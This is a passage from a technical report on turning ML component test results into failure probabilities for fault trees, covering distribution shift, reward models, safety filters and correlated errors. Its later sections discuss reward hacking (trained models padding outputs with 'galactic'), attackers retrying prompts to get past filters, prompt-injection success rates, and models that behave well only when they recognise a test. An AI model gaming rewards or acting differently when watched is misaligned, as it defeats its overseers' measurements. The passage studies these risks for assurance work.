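The miss rate in a particular hour can be far from the long-run average. Suppose the car has 100 encounters an hour, and the first 198 hours are so easy that all 19,800 ranges contain the true distance. Over those hours, the working rate climbs from 1% to 100% and the ranges shrink to nothing. If conditions then become very hard, the next 200 ranges can all miss before the working rate is back at 1%. The average miss rate over the 200 hours is exactly the promised 1%, but the rate in the last two hours is 100%. An analyst who entered 0.01 in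 the fault tree for those two hours would understate the failure probability by a factor of 100.

A tighter guarantee on the average miss rate can make individual predictions less reliable. A method with a constant 10% chance of missing would miss about 1,000 times in 10,000 predictions, give or take 30. To hold the count much closer to 1,000, a method has to make its prediction sets too small after a run with few misses. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this loss of reliability is unavoidable if the average must approach its target faster than 1 divided by the square root of the number of predictions. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size approaches it faster than that, so its coverage keeps oscillating even when conditions never change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives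 bounds for shorter periods, but they limit the miss probability at a given moment only under a further assumption about how smoothly coverage varies.

The method also needs the correct answer after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock volatility, where market data provide that answer every day. When a car misjudges a pedestrian's distance, the correct distance may never become available.

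### How much performance falls in practice

The classic demonstration is ImageNetV2, a second test set for the ImageNet photo collection. Recht and colleagues built it by almost the same procedure as the original, yet models did slightly worse on it (*LAION-C*, 2025). WILDS, a later set of benchmarks, tests models on entire places and periods left out of the training data. According to *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), its wildlife task trains models on pictures from 323 camera locations and tests them on pictures from 91 others, and its satellite task tests them on 17 countries missing from the training data.

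The ImageNetV2 gap persists in recent work, including *GRPO-TTA* (2026), which tested the image model CLIP, and *Fast and Useful* (2026), which trained a smaller network on 100 kinds of object. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five driving detectors on clear days only. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports on a wildlife classifier trained in Africa and tested in America. Two medical reviews, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* and *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, compare results on developers' own data with results from elsewhere. The table converts some of these results into error rates. For the pedestrian detector, which is one of the five driving detectors, the error is the share of labelled people it missed.

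| Component | Shift | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Network for 100 kinds of object | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 22.9% | 33.9% |
| Pedestrian detector | Clear day to fog | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Pedestrian detector | Clear day to night | 40.8% | 61.0% |
| Wildlife classifier | Africa to America | 15.2% | 83.8% |
| Lung scan classifier (missed cases) | Developers' data to outside data | 12.1% | 16.6% |
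| Parkinson's detector using brain recordings | One site to another | 0.6% | 4.7% |

Some shifts do little harm. Mahin and colleagues found that mean average precision fell by 0–3% in fog but by 50–63% at night. Another Parkinson's detector's error fell from 0.3% to 0.1% at a new site. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight models on 11 satellite-image tasks and found them consistently around 20% worse on shifted data, whatever their size or design.

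Some of these drops have causes other than the images. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) warns that datasets label and categorize objects differently, so a reasonable answer can be marked wrong on a new dataset. The African and American wildlife collections may not contain the same species, and Mahin and colleagues took their clear and bad-weather pictures from different datasets. Their night pictures included only 22 trucks, although trucks count for a quarter of the overall score.

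For a risk analyst, the main difficulty is that all these studies began with error rates far above 0.0001. The smallest rise in the table is 4.1 percentage points. Adding that much to a failure probability of 0.0001 would raise it to about 0.041, over 400 times as high. If shifts instead multiply the error rate, the table's factors of 1.2 to 8 would raise it to between 0.00012 and 0.0008. The Parkinson's detector that got worse had the lowest starting error and the largest factor, which hints that adding is closer to the truth than multiplying, but it is only one model.

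### A guarantee for the tasks in the calibration set

Robots encounter new tasks as well as new surroundings. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained a probe, a small second network that takes the first network's activations as input, to raise an alarm before the robot fails.

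They chose the alarm threshold to meet two targets jointly with 90% confidence: a maximum share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm, and a minimum share of failures that the probe catches in time. They repeated the procedure 14 times on simulated tasks, holding out some tasks each time. For false-alarm targets from 15% to 50%, the procedure certified no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target.

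In every certified run, both targets held on new attempts at the tasks used for calibration. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of certified runs and the early-detection target in 57–90%. Podolinsky and colleagues apply the guarantee only to the seen tasks and describe the results on unseen tasks as trends, not precise rates. An analyst can likewise use the early-detection target in a fault tree for familiar tasks, but unfamiliar tasks need a separate branch, for which the study provides no certified value.

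### Shifts that the system causes

The probe takes 6.8 seconds to train, which Podolinsky and colleagues consider quick enough to retrain it whenever the robot's control network or tasks change. A new guarantee takes longer because it also needs labelled attempts under the new conditions.

Retraining undermines old test results even if the demands stay the same, because the new model may fail on inputs that the old one handled. The earlier experiment in which 12 of 59 training runs failed shows that repeating the same recipe is no assurance. But the old results still have some value. The new model can fail where the old one succeeded only if their outputs differ, so:

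new model's failure probability ≤ old model's failure probability + probability that their outputs differ

Developers can measure the last term, the probability that the two models differ, without labels. If the models differ on 1% of encounters, the limit is again 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101. Developers can lower this limit by labeling only the encounters where the models differ. In 30,000 fresh encounters there would be about 300 of these, and if the new model is right in all of them, the rule of three limits the probability of newly introduced failures to 0.0001. The new model's failure probability is then at most about 0.0002. This takes about 300 labels instead of 30,000, but developers still need 30,000 encounters that played no part in the retraining.

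A component can also change its own later inputs. Suppose developers test a lane-keeping network on recordings of human drivers, who are near the edge of the lane in 0.1% of images. The network errs on 0.01% of images from the middle of the lane and 10% of those from the edge, so its measured error rate is about 0.02%. When the network steers, small errors carry the car to the edge more often than human drivers go there. If the car spends 5% of its time near the edge, the error rate rises to about 0.5%, or 25 times the measured figure, although neither the road nor the network has changed.

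Standard reweighting does not cover a network whose steering affects its later inputs. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that the method requires the new distribution to be fixed in advance, independently of the calibration data. Researchers have extended it to one step of feedback, in which the earlier data influence the next input, but a drive has thousands of steps. It is safer to let the network steer during the tests and count each whole drive as one demand. No test drive reproduces the more hostile feedback created by people who search for inputs that a component gets wrong.

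### How quickly monitoring would notice

The usual response to distribution shift is to monitor the component in use and withdraw it if it starts failing more often. This works less well when failures are rare or go unnoticed.

Suppose the detector's failure probability rises tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the operator learns of every miss. One reasonable rule is to raise an alarm after three or more misses in a period of 6,300 encounters. The alarm would go off in 95% of periods at the new rate and about 2.6% of periods at the old rate. A car with 20 encounters a day needs 315 days to complete a period, while a fleet of 1,000 such cars needs less than eight hours. At the old rate, the fleet would have a false alarm about every 12 days. Requiring five or more misses in 9,150 encounters would reduce false alarms to about two a year, and the fleet would still complete each period in 11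 hours.

This is a strong safeguard for a large fleet with a backup sensor that catches most misses. It is weaker when failures go unnoticed. A detector that misses a pedestrian does not record the miss, so the operator depends on the backup sensor, the driver or an accident report to learn of it. If only one miss in ten is discovered, the first rule needs 63,000 encounters, during which the detector misses about 63 pedestrians.

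An increase in the rate of a rarer failure takes proportionally longer to detect. If a catastrophic failure becomes ten times as likely, rising from one to ten per billion hours, the same rule needs 630 million hours of operation to detect the change, which is 72 years for a thousand machines running non-stop. About six failures occur before the rule detects the increase, however rare the failure is, and nobody would accept six air crashes before getting a warning.

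Operators can get an earlier warning by monitoring the component's inputs, which requires no labels. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared batches of 5,000 tissue images from two other sites with images from the model's own site, and found that differences in the inputs could serve as an early sign of possible changes in performance. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found a trade-off between how well detectors identify shifts and how quickly they respond. Operators can also monitor the component's outputs without labels. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated a network of hospitals and found that separate monitors for each site worked better than a single pooled monitor, where data from the other hospitals can hide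 a change at one.

An input monitor cannot detect a change in the correct output for the same input, and it may raise an alarm over fog that does not make the detector less accurate. It is also least sensitive to rare new inputs, which can greatly increase a small failure probability. If the failure probability is 0.0001, a new kind of input that the detector always misses would raise it tenfold by making up only 0.0009 of demands, or four or five images in a batch of 5,000.

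## Reward models and filters whose inputs are selected to exploit their errors

Reward models and safety filters often face a distribution shift in which inputs reach them because they get those inputs wrong. This is worse than most shifts, which are unrelated to a component's mistakes, as when winter brings more rainy nights whether or not a pedestrian detector can cope with them. Training against a reward model favours responses with high scores, including undeserved ones, and some users of a chat model keep looking for messages that its filter will let through. A failure probability measured on ordinary inputs can then be far too low, even though the component has not changed and every input was already possible during testing.

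### What a reward model can get wrong

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which response is better. The labels come from people or from another model. The reward model gives each response a number, and in the standard design, the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two numbers has a meaning:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

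A reward model makes an error when it gives the worse of two responses the higher score, so a score of 3 can't be right or wrong on its own. The model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs it ranks correctly.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts have four responses, only one of them right, so random guessing would score 25% on these. The best of more than 100 reward models averaged 84.1% over six kinds of task. It scored 98.4% at telling good answers from off-topic ones, but 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u".

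Such averages measure accuracy on the benchmark's responses. During training, a reward model scores only responses from the language model being trained, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when those responses differ greatly from the benchmark's.

### The best of a thousand responses

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but scores above every good one, and the reward model ranks everything else correctly. On random pairs its accuracy is 99.8%, since only about one pair in 500 contains such a response. But the system outputs a bad response whenever at least one of the n is of this kind. If the responses are independent:

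P(bad output) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

| Responses to choose from | Chance of a bad output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The reward model's average error is the same in every row, but the relevant demand is one choice among n responses rather than one score. An analyst who entered 0.001 in a fault tree for a system that picks from 1,000 responses would understate the failure probability by a factor of more than 600.

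Choosing among n responses can raise the probability of any kind of response at most n-fold, however the reward model chooses. If n is 1,000, a developer who wants at most one bad output in 1,000 could therefore show that the language model writes at most one bad response in a million. By the rule of three, this takes three million labelled responses without a bad one. It takes far less labelling to run the whole procedure 3,000 times and label only the outputs. The language model still has to write three million responses, but people need to check only 3,000 of them.

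### Training against a reward model

Reinforcement learning applies the scores earlier, by repeatedly adjusting a language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of taking this optimisation too far. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the scores the gold model gave its responses.

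The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's score kept climbing. The following formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the original model's average:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the distance between the optimised model and the original, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller β. In best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

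Part of the gap between the two scores is luck, because the highest-scoring of many responses probably benefited from an error in its favour. But if the errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score would still mean a better response on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping.

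The problem persists in current models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and story writing. The scores given by the reward models rose throughout, but on outside benchmarks the counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the story score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

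More training data lets developers optimise further, but with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 training pairs. The highest gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in most settings, so the exact form is uncertain, but linear or square-root growth in the number of pairs fitted much worse. If the square root of the logarithm is the right form, doubling the largest possible gain from a thousand pairs would take roughly a trillion, the fourth power of the original number.

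A reward model that developers use only in training does not belong in the finished product's fault tree. Its errors cause systematic failures in the language model, much as a faulty design tool causes faults in a bridge. The analyst needs the trained language model's failure probability, which testers can measure on that model's outputs. In best-of-n sampling, however, the reward model runs on every demand.

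### Benchmark accuracy and results after training

More accurate reward models usually give better results when selection is mild. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on other tasks. Benchmark scores were poor predictors of results in reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models, those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, while some with top scores hardly helped because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

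Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tested a measure of accuracy that ignores errors when the worse responses score below the language model's current average, since training makes such responses less likely anyway. This measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4.

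The location of the errors explains much of this. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses reward models that reverse the order of either the best or the worst responses. A model that reverses either half of the range ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, because it errs only when both responses come from the reversed half. Strong optimisation still leads to the best response if the worst half is reversed, but it leads to a response of middling quality if the best half is reversed.

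The effect of an error also depends on the type of optimisation. Shang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of training, that errors on sufficiently rare responses have a negligible effect, but the responses must be exponentially rarer the longer training goes on. The one-in-1,000 error in the table above could therefore be harmless in a short training run but ruin most outputs when the system picks from 1,000 responses, so no single accuracy figure can cover both uses.

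### Ensembles and retraining

One common defence is to average the scores of several reward models, so that an error by one counts for less. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof that averaging mitigates the problem, but it cannot remove errors that all the models share. By a formula in Afrin and Shihab (2026), *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, J equally noisy judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth only this many independent ones:

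J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Disagreement between judges does not reveal the error they share, because if every judge overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the response really were that good. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding such errors requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

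*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reward was the average judgement of four language models from different developers. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first and then declined, while the average judgement kept rising.

Developers can also collect new labels on the optimised model's responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with small models. Over-optimisation tended to shrink, especially when they kept the labels from all earlier rounds, but most methods gained little after the third round and some over-optimisation remained in every design. Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on the behaviours they had found it to reward, but this did not prevent further exploitation. It worked better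 to have a second language model look for such behaviours during training and write penalties for them. The final counselling score was 3.80 with these penalties and 3.37 without them.

### Why a filter's catch rate is not a failure probability

Suppose a safety filter catches 99% of the dangerous messages in a fixed test set. If future dangerous messages came from the same source, its failure probability would be 0.01. But people who want a dangerous answer can try again after a refusal and reuse whatever gets through. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same message, its failure probability is 1 on any message that has got through once. Attackers thus shift the operational profile towards the messages the filter misses, so its catch rate on the test set puts no useful limit on its failure rate in use.

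Ordinary users have no reason to look for harmless messages that the same filter blocks, so they don't select inputs to cause false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic filter meant to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused 0.05% of production traffic. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of that traffic. An analyst can use this figure like any other failure probability, as long as the traffic stays similar.

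### Counting attempts and effort

For misses, developers have begun to report how attackers' success rate grows with the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 does this for prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that an AI agent will read, to make it act against its user's wishes. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

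One point on this curve is not enough to calculate the rest. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attackers would succeed within 20 attempts, far more than the reported figure for 200. The chance of success evidently varied between attacks or tasks. An analyst therefore needs the measured rate at the number of attempts an attacker can realistically make. Limiting attempts per user lowers that number if users cannot evade the limit.

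Another measure is the effort an attacker needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares filters by how quickly expert testers found weaknesses and by the shortest time to a discovery. Testing of the final system took 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, according to United Nations University. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no attack produced answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. An earlier Anthropic prototype had also withstood thousands of hours of testing, but it refused many requests unnecessarily. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an updated version that raised refusals by only 0.38%, although the evidence for that version's robustness came from synthetic tests.

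The 198,000 attempts don't justify using the rule of three to claim a failure probability below 0.000015. They were not independent, because testers learn from each refusal, and they came from these testers rather than from future attackers. Hours are a somewhat better unit. The absence of a complete success in 1,736 hours supports an upper limit of about one per 580 hours, if discoveries arrive at a steady rate and future attackers are no more skilled or better equipped than the testers. Even then, 10,000 hours of attacks could produce about 17 successes. This limit also excludes attacks that worked on only some of the eight questions, which may be all an attacker needs.

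An attack method that works is like the hidden fault in the valve from the first section, which remains until someone finds and repairs it. Suppose attackers discover two such methods a year, and the developer takes five days to notice and block each one. The filter is then open to anyone who knows the current method for about ten days a year, or 2.7% of the time. An analyst could use this figure for informed attackers. Halving the time taken to notice and block a method would reduce it as much as halving the rate of discovery.

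### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. This could happen without any intent to deceive, for instance if training rewarded good behaviour mostly in conversations that looked like tests.

A model might break a rule in 10% of real conversations but never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognised 99% of tests, testers would see violations in 0.1% of them, a hundredth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise. If the model recognised every test, testers would see no violations, however often it broke the rule in real use.

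Reweighting test results cannot correct the estimated failure rate, because the tests don't include the inputs on which the model fails. Testers can make tests more like real use, but they also need evidence that the model cannot distinguish tests from real use. Without that evidence, a test with no failures is evidence only of how the model behaves in tests, and testers have to observe real use to estimate the failure rate there.

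### Figures for a fixed search

Failure probabilities can still be defined when a reward model selects the outputs. If a fixed reward model picks from 16 responses by a fixed language model to prompts from a stable source, a bad output is a random event, and testers can measure how often it occurs. The figure needs more conditions, as in "0.002 per output, for the best of 16 responses from this model to ordinary users' prompts".

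Testers then have to measure it again when the language model, the reward model, the number of responses or the source of prompts changes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example from a simulated glucose-monitoring task. The researchers' corrections to a faulty reward function worked for the amount of training used when making them, but the trained controller got worse when training ran much longer. They recommend keeping to the original number of training steps. A developer who controls the search can do that, so premise 4 can hold for a reward model.

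Failure rates are harder to give for filters because attackers decide how much effort to put into finding errors. A developer can still report how a filter performed for a particular population of users over a particular period. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic reviewed recent use of Claude Fable 5 and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. That is evidence about those users, to the extent that the review could recognise successful attacks, but it could become outdated within a day if someone published a method that worked.

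In practice, the analyst should give ordinary users and determined attackers separate branches in the fault tree. The branch for ordinary users can use a failure rate measured on real traffic. The branch for attackers needs the number of attackers, the number of attempts or hours each can put in, and the measured success rate at that level of effort. Tests of the filter can supply only the success rate, so the analyst should state the other two as assumptions and show how the total changes when they are ten times higher.

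## Combining component failure probabilities into a system figure

An analyst cannot combine the components' failure probabilities, even if each one is sound, without knowing how the components' failures depend on one another. This knowledge is the fifth premise. The fault tree for the automatic brake simply assumed that the detector and the backup sensor fail independently.

### Two detectors and the same hard scenes

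Take two detectors that each fail on 0.1% of scenes. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.001 × 0.001 of scenes, or one in a million. Now suppose that 1% of scenes are hard, perhaps because the sun is low. Each detector fails on one hard scene in ten and never on any other scene. Each still fails on 0.1% of scenes overall, so separate tests would give the same results as before. But the probability that both fail is now:

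0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Both detectors fail in one scene in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates predicts. If one detector has failed, the scene must be hard, so the other has a one in ten chance of failing too. Their failures are independent within the hard scenes, and are correlated overall only because hard scenes make both detectors more likely to fail.

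Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, proved the general result for conventional programs. They imagined all the programs that different programmers might write to one specification, and defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs met in use gives:

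probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ(x)

Here p is the average failure probability of a single program. Independently written programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, because otherwise the variance is above zero. In the example, the variance is 0.000099, which is 99 times p². Making failures rarer does not by itself make them independent, because the variance depends on how unevenly they are spread across the inputs.

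The theorem is about the average pair of programs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs and so never fail together. A developer might happen to have such a pair, but would need evidence of it.

Adding programs to a majority vote reduces failures less than it would if the programs failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about 0.02% of inputs, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the vote's failure probability below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17. Adding programs can even make the vote less reliable on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on a certain input, a single program has a 40% chance of being right, but a vote among many programs is almost certain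 to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee invented the distributions in these examples because nobody had measured a real one.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. All 27 then ran on the same million test cases. Six never failed, and the worst was correct on more than 99% of them.

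If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test in about 127 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, including two in which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake, and in their preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

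Redundancy still helped a good deal. By Knight and Leveson's counts, the average program failed on about 702 of the million tests, while the average pair failed together on about 13. For a system that is safe whenever at least one of its two programs is right, the second program therefore cut failures about 54-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the cut would have been about 1,900-fold. Knight and Leveson warn that redundant systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they do not reject them.

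They could measure the dependence because joint failures were common enough to count. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates that the most critical systems require. Checking that two programs fail together only once in a billion hours takes as much testing as checking that one program fails that rarely.

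### Shared errors among neural networks

Researchers often describe shared errors by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two components fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two components with the same failure probability p:

probability that both fail = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

In the two-detector example, ρ is only about 0.1, yet joint failures are 100 times as common as they would be if the detectors failed independently. At p = 0.001, even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint failure rate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) therefore concludes that redundancy can solve the testing problem only if the correlation is extremely low. In its experiments, the correlations between simple networks that processed the same sensor's data were well above that level.

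Language models also share errors. On the 500 calculation problems in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the correlation between the errors of any two of five models was between about 0.38 and 0.65. *The ORCA Benchmark* treats this partial overlap as an advantage for systems that combine models, which is reasonable when errors are frequent. If the same correlation held at a failure probability of 0.001, two models would fail together on at least 0.00038 of demands. Adding the second model would then prevent at most 62% of the first model's failures, compared with 99.9% if their failures were independent. Rare failures may be more or less strongly correlated than common ones, however, so this calculation shows only a possible risk.

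*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured joint failures in pairs of AI agents. When both agents ran on the same model, one failed 39.4% of missions and the other 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The first agent handed its work to the second, so some of the second agent's failures may have resulted from the first's. But agents that never saw each other's work also tended to fail on the same missions. Even with models from different vendors, an agent's odds of failing were about 18 times as high when the other agent had failed as when it had succeeded.

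Voting has had mixed results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a finding that models' errors become more strongly correlated as the models become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model, since a simple vote gives the weakest model as much weight as the best.

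An average error correlation can also hide shared failures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models as judges, found that when the models share a weakness on one group of inputs, their average error correlation can fall even as wrong majorities become more common. An analyst who monitored only the average would think the judges had become more independent.

Different kinds of sensor should share fewer errors than two networks using the same camera. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) errors are close enough to independent, although fog, rain and snow affect both sensors. In bad weather, the camera might miss a real object, while the lidar might report a nonexistent one because particles in the air reflect its light. Of these two errors, only the camera's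 contributes to a missed pedestrian.

That argument covers bad weather but not every common cause. Radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds causes outside the scene. Software can delay or freeze the data before the system combines it, and a calibration fault can shift the sensors' measurements relative to one another while each sensor still appears healthy.

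### BMW's traffic-jam system

The most complete case for combining component figures comes from BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind the system's development and regulatory approval.

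One example shows why BMW wanted to calculate the system's failure probability instead of measuring it. A vehicle has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the car's path. This happens about once in 50 hours of driving, a collision would be fatal one time in ten, and the engineers allow the scenario to cause at most one fatal accident per billion hours. The car may therefore fail to react in at most one in two million encounters. Supporting that figure by testing would take about two million successful trials, too many for either the road or a test track.

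The proposed design has a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own neural network, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. Werling and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a similar system for pedestrians. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The Bayesian estimate that starts from a flat prior gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss, so if their failures are independent:

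p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the whole system as a black box. The calculation appears to need only a hundredth as much data.

The calculated figure is lower than a whole-system estimate would be because it assumes that the sensors fail independently. If the car braked correctly in all 1,000 encounters, applying the same Bayesian formula to the whole system would give a failure probability of 1/1,002, or about 0.001. The sensor counts do not show that it did, because the two sensors with misses could have missed the same pedestrian once. If all the misses occur in a hard 1% of encounters, where the sensors miss 10%, 20% and 30% of pedestrians, their overall failure probabilities would still be close to the estimates. But the car's probability of failing to brake would be 0.00098,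 about 90 times the calculated figure.

Werling and colleagues state the independence assumption and describe the calculation as a first analysis. In a later example, they reduce the dependence by training each sensor's network on separate data. Most of their validation method addresses the causes of failure that the sensors still share.

### From common causes to an injury rate

The engineers begin with factor screening, a search for the conditions that most affect each component. Experts list candidate conditions, drivers test them in planned combinations on a test track, and a regression estimates the effect of each.

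The planning matters because conditions can interact. In one example, engineers want to know which of four conditions affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle blocking the lane: the vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. Changing one condition at a time takes 100 runs and identifies only position and speed. Trying all 16 combinations of high and low values takes 96 runs and also identifies the angle. The one-at-a-time runs missed the angle because they varied it only at low speed, and in the formula Werling and colleagues used to generate the data, the angle matters only at high speed.

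Engineers keep a condition with only a weak effect if it influences several components, because it could make them fail together. The selected conditions go into a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram the self-parking study used. In the blocked-lane example, speed, angle and position influence all three detection distances. These distances and the braking error determine the speed of any collision, which affects the probability of injury. The data for each link can come from its own source: customers' cars for the frequency and geometry of blocked lanes, test-track runs for the sensors' performance, and accident records for the injury risk.

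The diagram also connects sensors to other parts of the car. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. A model that treats these two effects as unrelated would underestimate how often late detections happen on wet roads.

When a sensor sometimes misses an object, the engineers can split the test results by common cause and estimate a failure probability for each group. In the two-detector problem, separate figures for low sun and for other scenes would let the network give the correct joint probability of one in 10,000. But someone must first have recognised low sun as a cause and recorded it in the tests. If nobody has, the analyst will multiply the figures without knowing that they are dependent. Some standard models add a general allowance for dependent failures, but Werling and colleagues note that its size is hard to estimate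 when failures are rare.

The next step is a stochastic simulation that draws 100,000 encounters from the network, each with its own speed, angle, detection distances and braking error. For each encounter, it calculates when the second of the three sensors would trigger the brakes, how fast the car would hit the obstacle, if at all, and how likely an injury would be. The average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 0.000056 per encounter, plus or minus 0.000011. That margin reflects only the limited number of draws, not uncertainty about the network itself.

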